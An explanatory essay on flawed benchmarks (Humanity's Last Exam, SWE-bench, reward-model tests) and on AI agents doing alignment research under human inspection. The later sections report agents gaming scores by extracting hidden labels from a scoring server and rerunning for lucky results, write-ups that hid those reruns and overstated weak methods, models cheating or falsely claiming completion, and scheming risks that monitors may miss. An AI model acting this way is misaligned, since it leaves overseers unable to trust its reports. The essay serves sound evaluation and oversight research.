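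A higher benchmark score does not rule out such biases. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) compared 24 models. Those with higher scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, were usually more accurate on questions about safety and morality (a correlation of 0.80), but they were no better at avoiding gender stereotypes (−0.37). An average bias score could hide this, because leading models tended to avoid stereotypes about race and religion but favour those about gender and jobs.

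### Do better scores produce better chatbots?

A reward model is only useful for training if the chatbot improves. Liu and colleagues trained two small chatbots with their best new reward model and with older ones. The scores are averages over four chat tests:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training with a reward model | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| With an older 8-billion-parameter Skywork model | 31.6 | 45.9 |
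| With an older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| With the new 8-billion-parameter model | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The benchmark gains carried over in this test. The chatbots trained with the new reward model scored slightly higher than the official versions from Meta and Alibaba. But AI judges grade these chat tests, so a bias they share with the reward model could count as an improvement. The table also shows that a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee a better chatbot, because training with the older 8-billion-parameter reward model made the Llama chatbot worse, although that reward model had scored about 93 on RewardBench.

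*R-Align* (2026) describes two AI raters that had similar benchmark scores and were each used to train the same chatbot. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the chatbot's performance kept improving in one and collapsed in the other.

Benchmarks for reward models use a fixed set of answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during training, the reward model scores only answers from the chatbot being trained, which may look quite different from the benchmark's. A flaw that the benchmark doesn't reveal can then determine what the chatbot learns.

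*RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a harder version of the benchmark, concludes that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training. It advises developers to reuse the recipe behind a top-scoring reward model within their own training process instead of downloading the model. For a recipe like Skywork's, that also means making a new verified seed. Before paying to extend the seed's labels to millions of pairs, a developer could train a small chatbot on the result and have people who didn't label the seed judge its answers.

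## An exam whose wrong answer keys passed both checks

A few wrong labels in the Skywork seed could affect millions of training examples. Wrong gold labels can also build up in a test if its makers keep only the questions that models get wrong. This happened with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities that AI companies use to compare their best models. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, organised the exam.

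Experts wrote the questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), each with an answer and a worked solution. The organisers first gave every question to leading models and kept it only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions that the models got wrong, and these went on to human reviewers. The reviewers didn't have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

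A model's answer can be marked wrong because the question is hard or because the answer key is wrong. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about a patient whose oculomotor nerve, which moves most of the eye's muscles, had failed completely. The answer key listed the reticular formation as the site of the damage, but the nerve starts in the midbrain. A model that gave the right answer would have failed the automatic check, and the question would have looked difficult.

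### How the model check concentrates wrong keys

Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, and 50 of them (5%) have a wrong answer key. Models appear to fail 95% of these, because they only occasionally make the same mistake as the writer. They also fail 15% of the 950 sound questions. The check keeps about 190 questions, of which about 48 have a wrong key and 143 are sound. A quarter of these have a wrong key, five times the original share.

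The general rule is:

odds of a wrong key after the check = odds before × (failure rate on wrong keys / failure rate on sound questions)

In the example, 1/19 × 95/15 = 1/3, or one wrong key for every three sound questions. Better models make this worse, because they answer more of the sound questions and so remove them from the exam:

| Sound questions the models fail | Sound questions kept | Wrong keys kept | Share with a wrong key |
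|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 48 | 9% |
| 30% | 285 | 48 | 14% |
| 15% | 143 | 48 | 25% |
| 5% | 48 | 48 | 50% |
| 1% | 10 | 48 | 83% |

Quick human review does little to reverse this. If reviewers caught 30% of the wrong keys and rejected 10% of the sound questions, the share of wrong keys in the main example would fall only from 25% to 21%. To get back to 5% without rejecting any sound questions, they would have to catch 84% of the wrong keys.

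The model check also makes the reviewers' job harder. It removes the easy questions, which are usually the quickest to verify. It also makes a useful warning sign uninformative. Normally, if several strong models' answers differ from the key, that is a good reason to recheck the key. But this was true of every question that reached the reviewers, so it no longer helped them tell bad questions from good ones. They could still have checked whether the models all gave the same alternative answer, though models often share wrong answers too.

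Even careful writers could have left the real exam with many wrong keys. About 19% of attempts got past the models, much as in the example. If 95% of the attempts with wrong keys got past them, an error rate of only 3.5% among all attempts would have given 18% of the 13,000 remaining questions wrong keys. This calculation is rough because some attempts were probably revised versions of the same question.

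### What the audits found

The organisers ran a public bug bounty until March 2025 and removed the errors that people correctly reported. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard page, they also looked for questions that a model answered correctly only with web search, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. This second step probably raised the share of wrong keys slightly, because a web search is more likely to lead a model to a correct key than to a wrong one.

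That July, the research organisation FutureHouse audited the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions, using its own literature-searching AI agent and independent experts (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). They found support for about half of the answers and classed another fifth as open to interpretation. Published research contradicted the rest, about 29% according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of vetted questions.

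Phan and colleagues did their own recount, and Zhai and colleagues, who work at the Chinese company Alibaba, later went through the whole exam. The results look quite different from each other:

| Who checked | Questions | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology | Published research contradicts the answer | About 29% |
| Phan and colleagues | Two audits of 200 questions | Experts disagree with the answer | 15.4% |
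| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagree with the answer | About 18% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | At least one expert disagrees | 25% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | Question or answer needed a change | About 26% of text-only questions (estimate) |

Much of the difference comes from what they counted. Suppose three experts review a correct answer and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting. At least one will object 14% of the time, but a majority will object less than 1% of the time. So a rule that counts any objection can make a sound exam look bad, while a majority rule can miss an error that only one specialist recognises. A conflict with published research isn't conclusive either, because papers can be wrong and an AI agent can misread them.

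FutureHouse's 29% also covers only chemistry and biology, so it isn't an error rate for the whole exam. The 15.4% is a better starting point, although the samples are so small that the true rate could easily be a few points higher or lower. Even at 15.4%, experts would dispute about 385 of the 2,500 answers.

### Correcting the exam

Zhai and colleagues checked each question, its answer and its worked solution separately. Outside experts judged each part, several models tried each question eight times, and the team's own experts made the final decision. When a question looked fixable, two independent groups of experts proposed repairs, models suggested more, and the team's own experts chose or combined them.

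The researchers kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Not all of the other 1,832 had wrong keys, because many revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect a model's score. The researchers report that on the text-only questions whose wording or answer changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%. On the full text-only set, it rose from 33% to 43%. If its accuracy on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones must make up about 26% of the set. The same calculation for six other models gives 24% to 29%.

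The seven models stayed in almost the same order after the corrections, but some gaps shrank. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 5.1 points to 2.4. A company weighing the two models' scores against their prices could have overpaid for a lead that was largely due to bad questions.

Part of the rise in scores could instead have come from changes that moved the keys towards the answers models tend to give. Models had helped to suggest repairs, and repeated failure by several strong models could trigger another expert review. However, experts made the final decisions and did not treat agreement between models as proof. Alibaba also makes the Qwen models, but there's no sign that the corrections favoured Qwen3-Max, which gained only 8.2 points on the full set, less than most of the others.

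The 689 uncertain questions are harder to deal with. In engineering and the humanities, the researchers often couldn't tell whether an answer was right, and more review by the same people wouldn't settle it. Phan and colleagues plan an updatable version, HLE-Rolling, which would at least let specialists resolve these questions over time.

### A coding test that people had already screened

More careful review at the start helps but doesn't remove the problem. In the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, models fix real bugs in open-source Python software. Hidden tests determine whether each fix works, so they serve as the gold labels. To build the benchmark, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 tasks, and kept 500.

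OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team confirmed any problem they found. The reviewers concluded that 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one set of tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the task description, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

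The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones that o3 struggled with. That is about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. Nobody had filtered this benchmark for tasks that models fail, as the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam had done with theirs, but improving models had a similar effect. As models solved more of the sound tasks, the flawed ones made up more of the remaining failures. The best score had reached 80.9%, leaving about 96 tasks unsolved, not many more than the roughly 82 with known flaws.

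But GPT-5.2 solved 31 flawed tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently with help from its training data. In one case, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description hadn't explicitly asked for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the software's release notes. All the models OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI therefore stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, urged other developers to do the same, and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro.

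OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. The best models already passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had the opposite flaw from "get_annotation", with tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass.

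### Using models to find wrong labels

A model's disagreement with a label makes a poor entrance test for questions, but it is a good way to choose which labels people should recheck. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues developed an early version of this idea in *Confident Learning* (2019), which they published in a journal in 2021. The method works on data sets that sort many examples into a few categories:

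1. Train a model on part of the data and have it give probabilities for examples it hasn't seen, repeating this until every example has some.
2. For each category, find the model's average confidence in that category on the examples that carry its label. This becomes the category's threshold.
3. Flag an example if the model's probability for a different category is above that category's threshold.

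Suppose the model gives "fox" an average probability of 0.6 on photographs labelled "fox". If it gives a photograph labelled "dog" a 0.65 probability of being a fox, the method flags the label. Each category has its own threshold, so the method doesn't flag too many labels just because the model is generally more confident about some categories. Counting the flags also gives an estimate of how often people confuse each pair of categories. The researchers found label problems in well-known data sets such as ImageNet, a collection of photographs, and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

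This is hard to apply to an exam where every question has its own answer. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu, et al., 2025) instead looks at which models answer each question correctly. If a test measures one general ability, models that do well overall should also tend to do better on each question. When weak models pass a question and strong ones fail it, the key or the grading may be wrong. The researchers measured how closely each question's results tracked those of the other questions, and sent the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks to human reviewers.

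On the benchmark where this method did best, reviewers confirmed 42 of the 50 flags (84%). On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, an expert found 16 faulty questions that an earlier revision had missed. In one problem, someone buys $5 worth of popsicles and $2 worth of ice cream bars. The automatic grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", the format used in the question, so models that answered in that format lost the point.

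The researchers also had OpenAI's o1 review the first 100 GSM8K questions before people did, and 98% of its flags were right. But almost all of the faults were in the grading, and grading faults are much easier to recognise than a wrong answer to a research-level question. High precision also doesn't mean the flags cover most of the errors, and none of the statistical methods Truong and colleagues tried found every faulty question.

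Their main method compares strong and weak models, so on an exam like Humanity's Last Exam it has nothing to analyse when every model fails a question. The method becomes useful only once newer models start to answer some of the questions. The researchers recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because models that are too similar provide less information. A sound question can also look suspicious if it needs a different skill from the rest of the test.

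A model's confidence can help reviewers decide which questions to check. When Zhai and colleagues repaired faulty question wording, the models' average confidence on those questions rose by 2 to 11 points, so low confidence can be a sign of an unclear question. A wrong key doesn't lower confidence, because the model isn't shown the key. To find wrong keys, reviewers can look for confident answers that were marked wrong.

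People are still needed to judge the flags, partly because they notice different faults than AI agents do. An automatic filter picked out 286 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, which both AI agents and human engineers then investigated. The engineers judged 249 broken, while the agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200. They differed most on overly lenient tests, which were the engineers' most common complaint on 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

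### Why correct answers need checking too

It is tempting to recheck only the questions a model got wrong, because that is where most of the visible errors are. But this makes the corrected score too high. Suppose a test has 1,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 of them with a wrong key. A model knows the right answer to 800 questions, including 80 of the 100 with a wrong key. The results are:

- On the 900 sound questions, it gets 720 points.
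- On the 100 others, it loses the 80 points it deserves, but gets 10 it doesn't deserve by choosing the same wrong option as the key.

The model's score is therefore 730. Reviewers recheck the 270 questions marked wrong and correct the 90 wrong keys among them, which raises the score to 810. The correct score is 800. The extra 10 points come from questions where the model gave the same wrong answer as the key, which reviewers did not recheck because they were marked correct.

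The correction also distorts comparisons with other models. Suppose a second model also answers 800 questions correctly, including five of those ten, and makes the same mistake as the first model on another two. The wrong keys deny it credit for the five correct answers and give it credit for the two mistakes, so it scores 797. The two models are equally accurate, but the first, whose failures determined which questions to recheck, now leads by 1.3 percentage points.

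Checking every question, as Zhai and colleagues did, avoids most of this bias. Also checking a random sample of the questions marked right takes less work. In the example, a sample of 200 from the first model's original 730 correct answers should contain about three wrong keys, which implies about ten in total. An estimate based on three errors is imprecise, but without the sample the developer would have no estimate.

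Reviewers should also reach their own verdict before they see the model's answer, as the engineers who checked SWE-Bench Pro did before reading the automatic analysis. If the model's answer swayed them, as the AI rater's verdicts swayed people in the fact-checking study, they would replace some correct answer keys with the model's mistakes, and the model's score would rise again.

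## AI agents doing alignment research under human inspection

AI agents that do research can run more experiments than anyone has time to repeat. Companies still want their help with alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarises an experiment from April 2026 in which agents far outscored two human researchers on one alignment problem. Wen, Qiu and colleagues give the details in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*.

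### A weak teacher and a strong student

The agents worked on *weak-to-strong supervision*, which means training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people in a future where they have to supervise models more capable than themselves. Many of its labels are wrong. A strong model would repeat these mistakes if it copied the labels perfectly, but its earlier training may allow it to do better than the weak model.

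The measure of success is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (accuracy with weak labels − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the weak teacher is right on 60% of test items, and the strong student would be right on 80% if it trained on correct labels. If the student reaches 70% after training on the teacher's labels, it has recovered half of the gap, so the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a negative PGR means it is worse.

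Both models in the experiment were small open ones, and the main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked a combined 800 hours over five more days and reached 0.97. In the example above, those scores correspond to 64.6% and 79.4% accuracy. The agents' work cost about $18,000.

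One of their methods resembles the Bayesian combination of a person and a model. It estimates how reliable the weak teacher is on each kind of item, then weighs the teacher's label against the strong model's own prediction. Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher picks B. On items like this one, the teacher picks B 60% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better. The odds for A are then 70/30 × 40/60 = 1.56, so the method trains the student as if A had a 61% chance of being better. The method reached a PGR of 0.78.

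People chose the problem, the models, the data and the measure of success, and gave each agent a vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. A server scored the agents' predictions against gold labels that the agents couldn't see. People then inspected the results and methods, threw out any that relied on cheating, and tested some of the others on new problems.

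Without the starting directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a much lower PGR, only about three times the human result. A fixed workflow, with set steps for planning and coding, also made them do worse, because they couldn't run a small, quick experiment before committing to a long one.

### Results on new problems

The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked to the scoring server and keep whichever happened to do well on the test. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set part of the search. The 0.97 is therefore probably too high, and results on problems the agents hadn't worked on are better evidence.

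The researchers applied the two best methods to judging mathematical answers and computer programs. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human result. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on coding, because it depended on the strong model's initial guesses, which were much worse for code.

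When Anthropic tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls the method the agents' most effective one, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that had scored 0.78. They suspect that they hadn't found a good way to draw out the large model's own preferences, which the method needs to correct the labels. The agents' ideas could still work at scale, but the trial shows that a high PGR on two small models is weak evidence that a company should change how it trains a large one.

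### How the agents cheated

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. On the coding task, agents wrote tests and ran the programs to see which ones worked. They also worked out which programs came from the same model, and which of these groups contained more correct programs.

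Some agents extracted gold labels from the scoring server. On a test of 1,000 items, changing one answer from A to B raises or lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, which reveals the right answer. The agents did this for the five items they were least sure about. Others trained the same model from many random starting points, kept the luckiest version, and used it to train the next one.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting the number of attempts helped only when the agents got around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under looser, more practical limits, they rationed their attempts and cheated in the same ways.

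Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified the cheating entries, and it considers the results valid for that reason, but nobody knows how many cheats the team missed. Testing on data from a different source wouldn't have caught every cheat, because some shortcuts on mathematics and coding also worked on that data. But a person who reads the method can see at once that a model that always chooses the most common answer isn't learning from its teacher, which the automatic score can't show.

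### Ten alignment failures

In a more practical follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) had agents search for training methods that would fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each proposed method got about half an hour of training on one chip.

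For each failure, the researchers tested methods on three to five public benchmarks and measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed. They combined these results with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero. They also rejected methods that significantly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

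These are the best scores, as reported in the first version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
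| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
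| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

The researchers withheld one benchmark for each of the ten failures from the agents, and the agents' top method beat the untrained model on all ten. The researchers then used the withheld benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, and tested the chosen ones further with Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through adversarial conversations. The chosen methods beat no training on almost every failure and conversation length. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The Petri results are much better evidence than the scores in the table, because nobody had used them to select the methods. When agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement didn't generalise.

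The agents produced 1,601 methods, far more than people could check by rerunning them, so models did most of the inspection. Before seeing any results, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method. One monitor, also a copy of Claude Opus 4.8, read the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data. Another checked that the paper matched the code. After the runs, a third check of the agents' work found cheating in 39 cases (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent had rerun an unchanged method, hoping to score better by chance. Only one cheating entry ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted.

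Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that its monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's reasoning still tends to reveal when it plans to cheat. Cheating would be harder to catch in a model whose reasoning didn't reveal it. The agents and their monitors were also copies of the same model, so they could share blind spots.

### Comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also gave 28 people with experience in AI safety up to eight hours each to come up with ideas on seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Giving agents a human idea as a starting point didn't improve their results.

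The researchers acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. People submitted an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents could try about 150 methods and learn from each result. The best of 150 noisy scores is also likely to be too high by chance. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of three points, the top score would be about eight points too high.

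How far the agents outperform people also depends on which ideas are compared. On deception, the agents' best methods closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while six people's ideas closed an average of 20%. But Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human idea, according to Anthropic. Chen and colleagues see the results as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

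In another test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best method, which used only about 2,400 training examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released model. However, the 65% came from the same audit the agent had been optimising for, and the early version had already received some training with alignment data.

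The researchers acknowledge other limits. The benchmarks and audits only approximate how a model behaves in real use. The team didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, and the methods may have damaged abilities that nobody measured. The agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. Researchers at leading companies, with more time and resources, might have had better ideas than the 28 participants.

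### How research can mislead without sabotage

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that research by AI agents could convince a company that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent tries to sabotage the work. Its main concern is the final safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If the estimate is low enough, the company releases the model and lets it help with research on its successor.

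The argument starts from a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria for success, while fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what an experiment implies, do not. People judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as whether a photograph contains a bus, but their judgement on others is systematically wrong. Alignment research involves many fuzzy tasks that people misjudge, because nobody can safely give a possibly scheming model the power to do serious harm and see what happens. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, and then judge how much these reveal.

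Human researchers make such errors too. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until new experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity changed their minds. They had time to test and replace their theories, but a company that wrongly declares a powerful model safe might not have time to correct its mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to catch than people's. Training agents on reviewers' approval would favour errors that reviewers miss, as in the experiment with time-limited reviewers. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it was being tested. Agents also produce so much work that people may rush their reviews.

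Some current models misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. People could easily recognise these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible. Later errors may be harder to detect. This is a prediction, but the selection effect makes it plausible.

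The most distinctive part of their argument is that people can draw the wrong overall conclusion from pieces of evidence that are each sound. Agents with the same weights and training data may make the same mistake in many studies. The studies and their reviewers can also share an assumption, such as a theory of why models behave as they do.

Suppose a new model has a 50% chance of scheming, and ten studies all find no sign of it. Each study would never flag a harmless model, but would miss scheming half of the time.

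- **The studies are independent.** A scheming model would pass all ten with a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. The chance that this model is scheming falls from 50% to 0.1%.
- **The studies share one assumption.** There is a 20% chance that the assumption is false, and then every study would clear a scheming model. If the assumption is true, each study would clear a scheming model 37.5% of the time, so that a single study is exactly as reliable as before (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5). A scheming model would now pass all ten about 20% of the time, and the chance that this model is scheming falls only to 17%.

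Someone who mistook the related studies for independent ones would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 170. A single study that tested their shared assumption could help, unlike further studies that relied on it.

Reading fewer papers doesn't fully solve the problem either. If an agent selects the ten most important ones for people to review, they have to trust its judgement of which papers matter. Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that existing forms of debate or methods for splitting up questions would be enough, because they lack a good way to combine uncertain answers that share a source of error.

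### When there is a measure to trust

Chen and colleagues reply that research on their ten failures is comparatively safe to automate because success doesn't depend on whether people find the research convincing. The first version of their paper said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The revised version says only that benchmarks or evaluations chosen in advance, rather than open-ended human judgement, determine whether a fix works.

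The weaker wording is more accurate. A persuasive write-up can't raise a benchmark score, which removes one important way for agents to mislead people. But people still have to decide whether the benchmark measures the right thing and whether its labels are correct. Humanity's Last Exam still had hundreds of disputed answers after expert review. Language models also grade some of the benchmarks in the August study, so a method could succeed partly by exploiting the grader's biases.

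The two groups disagree less than they seem to. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to set the targets and judge the evidence in the early stages of automation, much as they did in both Anthropic studies. They worry more about later stages, when agents will choose the measures and write the safety assessments themselves. A flaw in a measure would then spread to all the research that optimised it. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

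Anthropic hopes that success on measurable problems can help with the others, because better weak-to-strong methods could one day train agents to evaluate fuzzier research. Bowkis and colleagues object that if nobody can judge a task, nobody can directly confirm that a skill has carried over to it. In the April experiment, the researchers had correct labels, which people supervising superhuman models would lack. They used the labels to calculate the PGR, and without them couldn't have known whether a method had recovered 97% of the gap or none of it.

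### Agreement on what is worth doing

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that tests of AI agents as researchers mostly use narrow problems with solutions that are easy to verify. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied judgements about which of two AI safety research proposals is better, a question whose answer nobody can look up.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. One question was what research would help when defences score well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores.

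Before the discussions, researchers from different pairs preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion didn't improve overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But when a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion, others agreed 68% of the time. Researchers were that confident in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. Baig and colleagues built the final benchmark from 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had also scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with only 77% of the benchmark's labels, even though these are relatively clear cases.

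Recordings of the discussions help explain why. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. In another 23%, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. Experiments could settle some of these differences. In 21%, they disagreed about how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality, so there may be no single correct answer.

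Models agreed with the labels even less. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of them. The others, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which do very well on other tests of AI agents, scored close enough to 50% that they could have been guessing. With only 92 pairs, each score could be off by about ten points, so Fable 5's lead is uncertain. Some models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although they were instructed not to. When the researchers hid the question, models scored 17 points higher on pairs of proposals written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

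These results are a reason not to let a model choose research projects on its own, or to treat one expert's choice as correct. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may not need good taste if they can try many different ideas, and their nine agents did well that way. But this works only when experiments take little time and few resources and can be scored reliably, and a laboratory can't try out 135 projects that each take several months.

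### Write-ups that overstated the results

Even with a clear measure, people can't rely on an agent's own account of its work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI had agents try to invent a new training method. The researchers compared the results with a method people had recently published, which trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. The models being tested had never seen that method. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access.

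Neither method came close to matching the human method. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. It achieved only 15% when compared at similar training times and without the part of the gain that came from breaking the spirit of the task. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both agents had rerun nearly identical training and benefited from random variation, and their records show they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only briefly and only for some measures, while Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described their methods at length without making clear that the methods had little effect or borrowed from earlier work. Most of the individual statements were true,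 so a reviewer who only checked them one by one could easily have missed the problem.

The published method was probably in the newer models' training data, but they still couldn't fully match its results. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly reconstructing the method, and didn't mention where the idea came from.

Owen and Bye conclude that people would have to check all of an agent's research carefully, which makes it less useful. But the amount of checking depends on the claim. To test whether a method works, a reviewer can rerun it several times on new data and compare the average result with the original method's, using the same amount of computing. With a full log of the agent's attempts, the reviewer could also see whether the reported result was the best of three or of 300. In the August study, agents wrote papers in advance, which makes it harder to change the explanation after seeing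 the results but can't show that an idea is new or important.

Reviewers also need testing. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with help from other agents. This would extend the planted-bug test for code reviewers to whole bodies of research.

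## Experts who adopted the choices of their AI agent

Planted errors can show whether reviewers catch mistakes, but much of research consists of choices with no single right answer, such as what to measure. In a randomised trial of experts working with an AI agent, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, 2026) found that the agent's preferences determined most of these choices. The trial tested the usual assumption, described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), that the expert still makes them.

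### A coin flip behind each choice

The 50 participants were practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), they spent about an hour working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its farms, then recommended whether to extend or end the service. ITHome's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that the cooperative's board wanted productivity to rise by about 3% to 4%.

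Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions the analysts had to make, each with two defensible options:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per dollar of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | By their productivity levels, adjusted for other differences | By how much their productivity changed (difference-in-differences) |
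| Which farms to assess | All members | Only farms that enrolled |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | By how much each produces |
| What to recommend | Extend the service | End it |

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to switch if the data clearly supported the other option. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips or the instructions.

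The coin flip makes the agent's influence easy to measure. Suppose all the analysts ignore the agent, and 80% of them prefer yield per hectare. When the coin flip assigns the agent yield per hectare, 80% of analysts match the agent, and when it assigns the other option, 20% do. The average is 50%, and any other split of opinion gives the same average. The researchers would therefore expect 50% agreement if the agent had no influence.

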